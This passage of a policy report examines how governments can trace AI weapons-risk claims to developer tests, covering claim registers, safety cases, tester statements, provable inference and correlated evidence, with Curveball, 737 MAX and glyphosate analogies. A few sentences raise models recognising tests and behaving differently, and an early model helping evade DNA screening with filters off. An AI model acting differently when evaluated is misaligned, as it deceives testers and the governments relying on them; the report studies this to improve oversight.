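Claims 6 and 7 could also be affected, even though neither came from a company. Analysts who judged a group unable to make a weapon had to assume something about the help it could get. If they relied on Orrin's trial, removing claim 2 also removes part of the support for claim 7. Claim 6 is similar because a model might help a buyer get around DNA screening, and an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help with this when its filters were off.

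The judgement therefore doesn't stand as written. Estmark could still defend a narrower one: it knows of no domestic group that wants a biological weapon, and its own suppliers screen DNA orders, but it can't say how much the best closed models would help someone who tried. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends narrowing claims in a similar way when a model may have recognised that it was being tested. Its minimal report lists the original claim, the model version, the settings, the evidence the auditor had access to and the restricted claim that remains.

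Crossing out claims can also mislead. Claim 1 was that Orrin 3 beat the experts, so a reviewer who deleted it would make the country look safer. The exercise measures how much a judgement depends on the developer, not how much weight an unchecked developer claim deserves.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a method engineers already use to expose such dependencies, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Carmakers, health services and managers of high-rise buildings use safety cases, often with diagrams that connect each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report has much the same structure. It has eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, so a critic can challenge claim 3.4 without having to reconstruct the argument.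 The report's section on chemical and biological weapons is less formal.

A government could borrow the idea by adding a tenth column to the register to list the other claims that each claim relies on. In Estmark's case, the intelligence service would then have had to say whether claim 7 depended on claim 2.

The structure of the argument also affects how much confidence its conclusion deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to use confidence in the parts of an argument to work out confidence in its main claim. Suppose an attack in Estmark requires three barriers to fail: nobody wants a weapon, suppliers screen orders, and novices lack laboratory skill. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, all three fail once in a thousand cases. But a model that teaches laboratory skills may also help disguise a DNA order. If those two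 barriers always fail together, the chance rises to one in a hundred. Reviewers could miss that tenfold difference even if the register had a perfect source for every row.

### Where the trail goes cold

#### Government summaries

In the simplest case, reviewers can't trace a claim because the assessment cites another government's summary. A ministry that cites AISI's trends report, for example, can't record which model version was tested, because the report names no models. Officials can often avoid the problem by citing the original source, or by asking the summary's author for the missing details before publishing. If the author refuses, officials can still usefully record the details as "not disclosed".

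#### Confidentiality agreements

Testers often can't share what they know. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules probably help METR get access at all, but they also mean a reviewer who asks which model METR tested may get no answer.

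Even a parliamentary committee can be refused an unredacted report. On 27 November 2026 the British House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, defended the redactions but accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

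The report is not about weapons, but weapons results would raise the same conflict more sharply. Byrne's distinction seems right, though a company might reasonably doubt that a committee of politicians can keep technical secrets. A foreign reviewer would have less standing than a parliamentary committee in a country where Anthropic has an office.

These terms are easier to settle before a test than after it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous AI abilities to the US government, suggests written agreements in which the developer or tester provides complete information and the government promises to protect it and use it only as agreed. The reports would identify the developer or evaluator and the model, and list the tests, the results and the parties involved. They would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training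 methods because these are commercially sensitive.

A claim register doesn't need to include trade secrets. Even where secrecy justifies withholding the evidence, it is a poor reason to leave the provenance field empty. The proposal doesn't say how countries should exchange such reports, including whether the American and British institutes should share evaluation results.

#### Classified intelligence

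An intelligence service won't reveal its source to a foreign reviewer, and a contract is unlikely to change that, but the service can still disclose how good it thinks the source is. Many services use a two-part grade called the Admiralty code, with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. B2 means a usually reliable source and probably true information. Estmark could attach a grade to each report behind claim 7 without exposing anyone. The reviewer couldn't check the grades, but would at least know if the claim depended on a single doubtful informant.

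#### Hazardous details

Some test questions and transcripts are too dangerous to send to reviewers. For claim 5, Estmark has the reviewer read the 120 questions under supervision in a secure room, take no copies and leave with only an agreed conclusion. This protects the material, and a specialist could still spot questions that were too easy or irrelevant. But other states then have to trust the reviewer, much as they would otherwise have had to trust Estmark. Sending two reviewers from countries that distrust each other would help, provided Estmark admitted both.

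#### Replaced models

Even a complete record of which claims were checked may concern a model that nobody uses any more. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models that existed on 15 July. By November, when METR published its review of the section on automated research, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The report also covered an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, so outsiders could not have tested it without the company's help.

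A register can't prevent this, but its date and version fields make it visible. Governments could also ask developers to keep a tested version available to reviewers for about a year after a national assessment cites it. The developer would need some computing and storage for this. Access would need the same controls as before, because an old model may still be dangerous.

### Signed statements from testers

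A short statement from the tester would fill many of these gaps without exposing the evidence. METR's reviews are a usable model. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review with two brief notes, one on what they had seen and one on Anthropic's power to veto or redact the review. In its report on four companies, METR stated in one sentence that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

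METR was more specific in an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report. It listed the non-public material it used: a version of the report containing five passages left out of the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this material, so that readers could see which parts of the review they had to take on trust.

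If the foreign institute had issued such a statement about Orrin 3, including whether it had attacked the safeguards itself, the reviewer could have settled the main doubt about claim 4 without the institute having to disclose any specific attack.

A digital signature on the statement would prove that the institute issued it and that nobody had altered it since. The technology is ordinary, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the three cloud vendors whose commercial testing services it examined, including Amazon and Google, cryptographically signs its evaluations. Readers therefore have to rely on the developer's honesty. A signature would make it harder to misquote the tester or deny the statement later, though it would not make the tester honest or competent.

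### Fingerprints for models

A fingerprint, which computer scientists call a hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of parameters produces a different string. Estmark can publish the fingerprint of Pell 2, and anyone who downloads the model can check that their copy matches. Outsiders never get a closed model's file, so they need some other reason to believe that the fingerprint belongs to the model that was tested.

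*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using secure hardware to record which test was run on which model. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted questions, to a sealed part of a processor, so the developer can't read the questions and the auditor can't copy the model. The hardware runs the test and produces a single result. It then signs a record that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test software and the questions, and the record goes into a public log.

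This would suit weapons tests, because neither side has to reveal its most sensitive material. But the prototype ran only a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and was about 100 times slower. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the full version scored 58.9% on the ordinary processor, so a test like this could understate what the full model can do. Schnabl and colleagues think better hardware could cut the cost to about five times that of an ordinary processor. Everyone would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

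Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a newer method that relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. A provider commits to a particular model, then produces a cryptographic proof that each answer came from it. If testers and customers receive proofs tied to the same commitment, a reviewer knows that they used the same model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the prototype works on a model with 400 billion parameters, much closer in size to a commercial product. FlashProve needs roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing per processor as running the model normally.

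That takes too much computation for everyday use but might be acceptable for a test. The prototype handles about 110 tokens a second, so 300 questions of about 1,000 tokens each would take one processor around 47 minutes. An attempt at one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks can use 100 million tokens, which would take about ten and a half days. For now, the method looks practical for question benchmarks but much less practical for the long tasks that reveal most about cyber risk.

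The software also needs checking, because Anthropic won't promise that its paper, formal proofs and running code describe exactly the same system. A proof about the model also doesn't show which filters were operating around it, so reviewers would still have to take the safeguards field on trust.

### Correct provenance, wrong conclusion

If every entry is honest and complete, a register can show which test of which model a claim came from, but not whether the test was any good or the conclusion follows. METR, for example, knew which evidence Anthropic's February report relied on and still found it inadequate.

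A claim that has a good source but leaves something out is more dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters against help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where people rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report.

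Suppose an official had written in January 2026 that Anthropic protected its latest models with such filters. The official could have cited the company's own report, named the right version and entered "on" under safeguards. A reviewer would have traced the claim to its source in minutes and found nothing wrong. Requiring the official to record whose traffic the filters covered might have raised the right question, but the reviewer would have needed Anthropic's internal records to check the answer.

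## If many states report the same result, how much does it prove?

A reviewer who compares ten countries' claim registers may find that all ten trace the same reassuring claim to one developer. Suppose ten governments, including the fictional Estmark's, each report that Orrin 3 scored below the threshold for serious uplift, and each cites Orrin's model report. All ten reports then rest on the same test. Their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it looks, as a short calculation shows.

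### What one test result is worth

Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Orrin 3 gives serious uplift. When a model does give serious uplift, the test result is still "below threshold" 40% of the time, perhaps because the testers failed to draw out everything the model could do. When a model does not give serious uplift, the result is "below threshold" 95% of the time. All three figures are invented for the example.

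In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like Orrin 3, 200 give serious uplift, and 80 of those pass the test. Of the other 800, 760 pass. So 80 of the 840 models that pass, or about 9.5%, are dangerous.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. Let U mean "the model gives serious uplift" and B mean "the test says below threshold". P(U) is the chance of U before the test, P(B | U) is the chance of B if U is true, and P(U | B) is the chance of U once the reviewer has seen B:

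P(U | B) = P(B | U) × P(U) ÷ [P(B | U) × P(U) + P(B | not U) × P(not U)]

= 0.40 × 0.20 ÷ (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.095

With several results it's easier to use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance equals odds of 0.25. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, P(B | U) ÷ P(B | not U), which here is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. One result lowers the odds to about 0.105, which is the same 9.5% chance.

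The chance of serious uplift is still 9.5% after ten reports, and would be after a hundred, because every report after the first has a likelihood ratio of 1. Once Orrin has published its result, a ministry that copies it will write the same sentence whether or not the model is dangerous. A careless reviewer would multiply the odds by 0.42 ten times, once for each government, and wrongly conclude that the chance was about 0.004%, or one in 23,000.

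One further test that is independent and equally accurate would provide much stronger evidence. It would pass 32 of the 80 remaining dangerous models and 722 of the 760 harmless ones, which lowers the chance that a model that passes is dangerous to about 4.2%. "Independent" here means that the tests' mistakes are unrelated, so a dangerous model that passes one test is no more likely than other dangerous models to pass the other. Two good tests will still agree most of the time because both are usually right.

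Counting copied results as separate evidence is most dangerous when somebody disagrees. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines one person who judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements, while millions of others judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person says female and the millions say male, an onlooker should think the two about equally likely, because only two methods are being used.

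Suppose nine governments repeat Orrin's result, and the tenth runs its own equally accurate test and finds serious uplift. That finding is twelve times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't (60% against 5%), so the chance of serious uplift rises to about 56%. A reviewer who counted the nine repeats as separate evidence would put the chance at about 0.1% and dismiss the finding of the only government that ran its own test.

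### When reports are partly independent

Many real cases fall somewhere between a copied result and a separate test. Two institutes might write their own questions but use the same software to run the model. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, r. Here r measures how far the reports' errors go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the reports are always wrong at the same time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from 1965 for the effective number of independent reports:

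effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the actual number of reports. The formula comes from the way averages behave. If one measurement has a variance (its average squared error) of v, the average of n independent measurements has a variance of v ÷ n. If every pair of measurements has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1) × r. The effective number is how many independent measurements would have given an equally precise average. For ten reports with a correlation of 0.9, it is 10 ÷ 9.1, or about 1.1.

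| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 10 reports | Effective number for 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of independent reports can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between reports, however many states report. At a correlation of 0.5, the ninety extra reports together add only about as much evidence as a fifth of one independent report.

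The effective number describes precision, so a reviewer shouldn't use it in Bayes' rule as a count of tests. But a direct calculation for Orrin 3 gives a similar result. If some common cause gives all ten tests the same result nine times out of ten, and the tests are otherwise independent, their correlation is 0.9. Ten passes then lower the chance of serious uplift to about 9.0%, only slightly below the 9.5% after a single pass.

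Nobody knows how strongly the errors in national assessments are correlated. Measuring this would take many cases in which the right answer is known, and there are none for weapons uplift. Researchers have measured it for AI models that grade other models' work. Kohli gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 language questions that 100 people had each already answered. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

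Choosing markers from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten small open-weight markers counted as about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but counted as only 1.4 because their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Combining strong and weak models added more independent evidence than combining strong ones alone. The researchers could not identify the cause, so it would be rash to assume that the best government institutes share errors for the same reason. But the result does show that separate ownership and high accuracy are poor evidence of independence.

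This already matters for weapons tests. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a jury of three AI models from different developers marked several of the biology tests behind a rating of "Limited" risk. If the jurors' errors were as closely related as those of the three leading models, the jury's three marks would be worth fewer than one and a half independent marks.

Correlation between reports also doesn't show why they overlap. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes sources that use the same evidence, sources that talk to each other, and sources with similar training, all of which can produce the same pattern of agreement. In the experiments it reviews, people judged the effect of similar training fairly well but failed to notice that sources with the same evidence were redundant. Ten ministries that cite the same model report are redundant in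 this way.

### How one defector came to look like many sources

Intelligence services have made this mistake, with serious consequences. Circular reporting occurs when several parties repeat one source's claim, so that it seems to be independently confirmed. In the years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, much of the American case on Iraqi biological weapons came from a defector codenamed Curveball. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by a US commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reconstructs what happened.

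Curveball claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled access to him and passed what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Its human intelligence branch saw itself as a conduit and did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth.

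In October 2002 the American agencies' joint assessment attributed its claim about the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, there were three sources, with one report each. One later retracted his statement. The CIA and a foreign service had already judged another to be a fabricator, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning about him in May 2002. But nobody recalled his report, so analysts used it again. American officials never learned who supplied the information in the remaining report.

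Repetition made the evidence look even broader. According to UPI (2005), the commission found that the president's daily briefings gave the impression of "many corroborating reports" when there were very few sources. In the autumn of 2002, a senior CIA officer heard that Curveball might be a fabricator but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. Officials who did look for corroboration sometimes confirmed only incidental details. One CIA manager objected that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to a particular place, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

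Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the same sources at the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of mobile weapons factories, and in May 2004 the CIA declared Curveball's reporting fabricated. The commission thought that allied services had seemed so unanimous about Iraq partly because they shared intelligence, and even analysis, without saying where it came from. States could seem to agree about AI for the same reason if they share their assessments without saying where the evidence came from.

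The comparison with Curveball is imperfect, since he lied and a developer's result may well be correct. A published model report is also much easier to identify than a secret informant. But governments would have the same trouble withdrawing a bad result. Hansard (2004) records that Britain's foreign intelligence service formally withdrew an allied service's reporting on Iraqi biological agents in 2004. No comparable system appears to exist for withdrawing AI test results. If a developer corrected a score that ten governments had cited, each would have to notice the correction itself.

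### What makes separate tests fail together

Governments could avoid circular reporting by each running a test, and still all make the same mistake.

Different states might use the same test questions. Reed and colleagues found versions of one virology test in all three of the developers' reports they examined. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists it among the three public benchmarks that developers used most often for biological risk. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A government without its own question writers would probably choose from the same few benchmarks. Shared questions make scores easier to compare, but if they leave out a skill that an attacker needs, every state that uses them will miss it.

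Weak elicitation can affect tests with entirely different questions. Ten teams that each ran a model with its default tools and stopped after a few days would probably all underestimate its capabilities.

A shared contractor can bring the same questions, tools and habits to every client. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, reports in *2025 in Review* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited its work in model cards or risk frameworks. It also publishes scores for models from nine companies. SecureBio doesn't appear to go easy on its clients. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI's model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%. But even a candid tester has blind spots, and a government that hired SecureBio to check OpenAI's biology results could share them.

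Finally, a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could mislead every tester at once.

### Does it mean anything that nobody objected?

A defender of the ten assessments could reply that governments don't copy blindly. Each had scientists who could have rejected Orrin's result, and none did. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a similar argument, which Barnett discusses with an example of students taking a logic exam. On this argument, if Chad copies Beth's answer after checking it, or after considering whether she is reliable, his agreement adds some evidence to hers.

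Barnett accepts this but asks whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. If Chad was certain to copy Beth whatever she wrote, their two answers count as one. So the silence of ten governments is evidence only if they might have spoken up.

Suppose each government has a 5% chance of noticing and saying so if Orrin's result is wrong, and none would ever object to a correct result. If their chances are independent and ten governments raise no objection, the chance of serious uplift falls from 9.5% to about 5.9%. If just one government checked the result, with a 50% chance of catching an error, and raised no objection, the chance would fall from 9.5% to 5.0%.

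Even the 5.9% is probably too generous, because the ten governments read the same document. If one of them misses a flaw, as readers could easily have done with o3's virology score, the others will probably miss it too. A government may also keep quiet because it has no suitable staff or doesn't want to offend an ally. One that doubts the claim may leave it out of its assessment, and the reviewer will then see only the assessments that include it.

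The allied services' endorsement of Curveball proved little for similar reasons. At a meeting in 2001, all the participating services judged the core of his reporting reliable. In January 2003 a CIA station reported that the service handling him had discussed him with the Americans and others, but that "no one has been able to verify this information".

Governments that rerun the developer's test provide more evidence. Pilditch and colleagues explain that repeated readings from one instrument can increase confidence in that instrument if its reliability was in doubt. If ten governments rerun Orrin's test and get the same score, Orrin probably didn't misreport the score or run the test on a broken set-up. But the test could still be too easy or measure the wrong skill.

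A reviewer can judge how much weight to give a government's agreement by asking what the government did to check the claim before repeating it, what would have made it object, and whether it has ever rejected a developer's result. If a ministry has rejected two such claims in the past year, the reviewer has some reason to take its acceptance of a third seriously.

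## What happened when regulators in other fields relied on company data?

Regulators of aircraft, pesticides and nuclear plants have worked from company data for decades, and other countries have relied on those regulators. An AI developer's test results would reach other countries in much the same way, through a national assessment. In those older fields, how far other countries could rely on a company's finding depended largely on what the regulator had checked.

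### How Boeing staff came to approve Boeing's work

A new airliner needs a certificate from the regulator of the country where it is designed, which for Boeing is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Regulators elsewhere then validate the certificate, usually under agreements that let them accept most of the FAA's findings without repeating the work. The FAA also authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of a design for it. A Boeing engineer could therefore make a finding about a 737, a Boeing colleague could approve it for the FAA, and regulators in Indonesia or Ethiopia could receive it as the US government's judgement.

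The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed minutes after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, and another crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, and new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) played a central part in both. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) traces MCAS to the size and position of the MAX's engines. Boeing added the software so that the aircraft would still handle like earlier 737s.

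MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and then do it again. The FAA's (2021) review of the aircraft's return to service lists the reliance on one sensor and the repeated activation as its first two safety issues.

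After the second crash, the FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the system. The panel had an independent chair, Christopher Hart, and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. It published its findings in October 2019 as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*.

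### What the international review found

The FAA initially let Boeing's delegated unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and handed over more as the work went on. It also handed over to the unit safety documents about MCAS that it had first kept for itself. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

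The panel found that some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but Boeing's description of it was scattered across several documents, many of them revised from documents for the previous 737, and separate groups at the FAA each received only part of the information. A decision to remove MCAS from the draft flight-crew manual also kept the FAA board that assesses pilot training from fully understanding the system. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) simplified these findings to Boeing withholding key information from pilots and regulators.

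The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design. If the agency's specialists had understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

During the project, Boeing also extended MCAS from high-speed manoeuvres to low speeds, which made a fairly benign system much more aggressive. Nobody updated the certification plans to describe the extension.

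The rules made it easier to miss the danger. A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft has to examine what it changed and whatever the change affects. This rule did not cover the sensor, which was the same as on the previous 737 and affected MCAS without being affected by it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and recommended extending it to parts of the aircraft that affect what was changed.

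Some of the reassurance rested on assumptions that nobody had properly tested. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait three seconds after recognising a fault before they react, often with one more second allowed for recognising it. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to correct. The panel found no studies to support these times. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

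The probability calculation was questionable too. The MCAS failure that Boeing classed as hazardous could have a probability of no more than one in ten million. In its safety assessment, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by one in a thousand to allow for how often the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system could fail a thousand times as often and still meet the requirement. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was intended for choosing test flights and that Boeing should not have used it to lower the estimated risk.

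There were also signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle questions inside the company before involving the FAA's experts.

Most aviation authorities delegate, and the panel thought even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

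### What changed after the crashes

After the second crash, other regulators stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the MAX the next day, 11 March 2019, the EU's aviation agency, EASA, did so on 12 March, and the FAA followed on 13 March. EASA then reviewed the redesigned aircraft itself, with its own test flights, and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA. It also said it would examine American designs more independently in future. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. AviationPros had described the panel's report as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among regulators, and the staggered return to service supports that description.

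In the United States, the FAA appointed a board of independent safety and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and managers are prohibited from interfering with those employees. The Act also bars the FAA from delegating certain findings about new critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

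Much of this applies to AI. The EU's AI Office began enforcement with 36 staff, fewer than the 45 who oversaw Boeing, and it deals with several developers whose models change every few weeks. A government could have every document it needs and still miss a danger if the important facts are spread among them. Untested assumptions are a problem in both aviation and AI. For example, OpenAI's thresholds for some of its biology tests are provisional.

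The EU's code of practice has a rule much like the one about modified aircraft. A developer does not have to bring in outside evaluators if its new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. But a model that seems similar to earlier ones can still behave differently. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, unlike its predecessors, rarely refused to help people get around DNA screening when its biology filters were off.

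But an aviation regulator has powers that hardly any government has over AI. Airliners may not carry passengers without a certificate, and a regulator that changes its mind can ground every aircraft of that type within a day, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Failures are also easier to recognise in aviation. A crash is public, and investigators usually recover the flight recorders, but a government might never find out that someone had used a model to help with a weapon.

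### How company text entered a government assessment of glyphosate

The EU delegates less in pesticide approval but relies similarly on company data. Manufacturers send a dossier of safety studies to one member state, the rapporteur, which writes a draft assessment. Other member states and the public comment on the draft, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews it and adopts a conclusion. The European Commission and the member states then decide whether to approve the substance.

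Germany led the assessment when a coalition of pesticide companies, including Monsanto, applied to renew the approval of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. Its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) evaluated the risks to human health and concluded that glyphosate did not cause cancer. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a probable human carcinogen. The contradiction led people to ask who had actually written the German assessment.

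A group of members of the European Parliament commissioned *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, for which Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019) used software to compare the authority's assessment with the companies' dossier. They counted copied text as plagiarism if the authority had presented it as its own work.

| Part of the German assessment | Authority | Copied text | Plagiarism |
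|---|---|---|---|
| Published studies on health | BfR | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Industry studies on health | BfR | 81.4% | None |
| Published studies on the environment | German Environment Agency | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The highest share of copying is probably the least troubling, because the BfR had explained that it would reproduce the companies' summaries of their own studies, and it added clearly separate comments. It gave readers no such warning in the chapters on published studies.

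The BfR also copied judgements in those chapters. All 58 of its reliability ratings for published studies came from the companies' dossier, and none of the studies on glyphosate or its commercial products counted as relevant or reliable. Even the BfR's explanation of how it had approached the published literature came from the companies.

The rating system may also have favoured industry. A scientist at the chemical company BASF devised it with colleagues in 1997. According to Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, a study can earn the top rating only if it follows Good Laboratory Practice, a quality standard introduced to prevent fraud in industry studies. Academic studies usually don't follow this standard, so they usually can't earn the top rating, however good their science is.

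The copying misled at least one expert reader. Eberhard Greiser, a German epidemiologist, accused the BfR of scientific falsification because it had criticised published studies for faults he couldn't find in them. The passages he quoted came from the companies' dossier, so he had mistaken the industry's opinion for the BfR's. The German agriculture ministry had made the same mistake in 2015, when it told parliament that BfR staff had written all the assessments in the relevant chapters.

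The study's origins are a reason for some caution, because Burtscher-Schaden works for the Austrian branch of Friends of the Earth and had already published a book critical of the glyphosate assessment. However, two outside plagiarism experts reviewed the study, and other researchers can repeat its text comparison. The percentages are therefore more reliable than the study's claims that the BfR meant to deceive its readers and that the copying influenced the agency's conclusions.

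### Is copying checked text normal practice?

The BfR rejected the accusation in 2017. Its *Glyphosate assessment* says it is standard practice in Europe and worldwide for authorities to use passages from applicants' documents after reviewing them critically. It adds that authorities do not run their own experiments under the statutory procedure, and that the EU had assessed more than 450 other approved pesticide substances in the same way. The BfR argued that an authority has no reason to rewrite a company's description of a study if the description is correct. It also said that it had deleted numerous passages that were false or scientifically unsound.

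This defence is reasonable for copied descriptions but much weaker for copied ratings, because a rating is a judgement and readers need to know whose it is. It is also hard to argue that copying on this scale was normal practice, because the German Environment Agency's staff, who assessed published studies for the same application, copied only 2.5% and wrote the rest themselves.

The BfR had better arguments for its conclusion. After the cancer agency's verdict, the BfR re-examined the original studies and wrote an addendum, which became the main basis for the EU's judgement on cancer. Authorities in the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and New Zealand also concluded that glyphosate should not be classed as carcinogenic. Their agreement helps check how the BfR interpreted the evidence, but it is a weaker check on the evidence itself because they all drew on much the same company studies.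 Copying makes it harder to tell how much checking took place, though it does not show that the conclusion was wrong.

It also became unclear who was responsible for the report. Andreas Hensel, the BfR's president, told a parliamentary committee that it was "not the BfR's report but that of the member states and of EFSA", according to Agence Europe's *PEST special committee on evaluation of pesticides*. Hensel described the formal procedure accurately. But if the first authority relies on later reviewers to catch errors, and those reviewers assume the first authority has already examined the text closely, the text may never get a close examination.

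### What the EU changed

By then, more than a million people had signed a European citizens' initiative that called for a ban on glyphosate and complained about secret industry studies, among other things. The EU responded with *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), which has applied since 27 March 2021, according to ANSES's *The European Transparency Regulation*.

Companies now have to tell EFSA about every study they commission or carry out to support an application, including its scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. Laboratories in the EU have to report the same studies separately, so a company can't easily hide one. If an application relies on an unreported study or leaves out a reported one, EFSA treats the application as invalid unless the company has a good reason. The company can reapply once it has reported or submitted the missing study, but EFSA doesn't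 start assessing whether the new application is valid until six months later.

EFSA publishes the studies once it accepts an application as valid. Companies can ask it to keep certain commercial details secret, such as a manufacturing process, but must show that disclosure could cause significant harm. After publication, the public can point out relevant research that the company missed. For renewals, people can also comment on the design of studies before the company carries them out.

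In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission EU-funded verification studies. Under the law, Commission experts also had to visit laboratories by March 2025 to check whether they followed the required standards.

Companies still produce and pay for most of the evidence. The European Union justifies this by arguing that people are safer when a company has to prove its product is safe than when the authorities have to prove it is dangerous. That is also a good argument for making AI developers test their models. But none of these measures would stop an authority from copying a company's judgement into its own report.

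An advance register would make it harder for AI developers to drop an unwelcome test quietly. It would need a narrower scope, though, because developers test their models constantly during training and notifying a regulator every time would be pointless. A sensible rule might cover only tests that a developer intends to cite in a public safety claim, although a company could try to evade it by calling a test informal if the result is bad. The six-month penalty works because a pesticide maker can't sell an unapproved substance, but an AI developer usually needs no approval and may have replaced the model twice in that time.

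Full publication is also less suitable for weapons tests, whose results could themselves be dangerous. The EU's rules let companies protect commercial secrets but were not designed for such results. Verification studies are harder to arrange too, because a laboratory can't buy a version of a closed model with the safeguards removed. A laboratory checking a study of glyphosate can buy the substance and test it without asking the manufacturer, and the substance will be the same in ten years.

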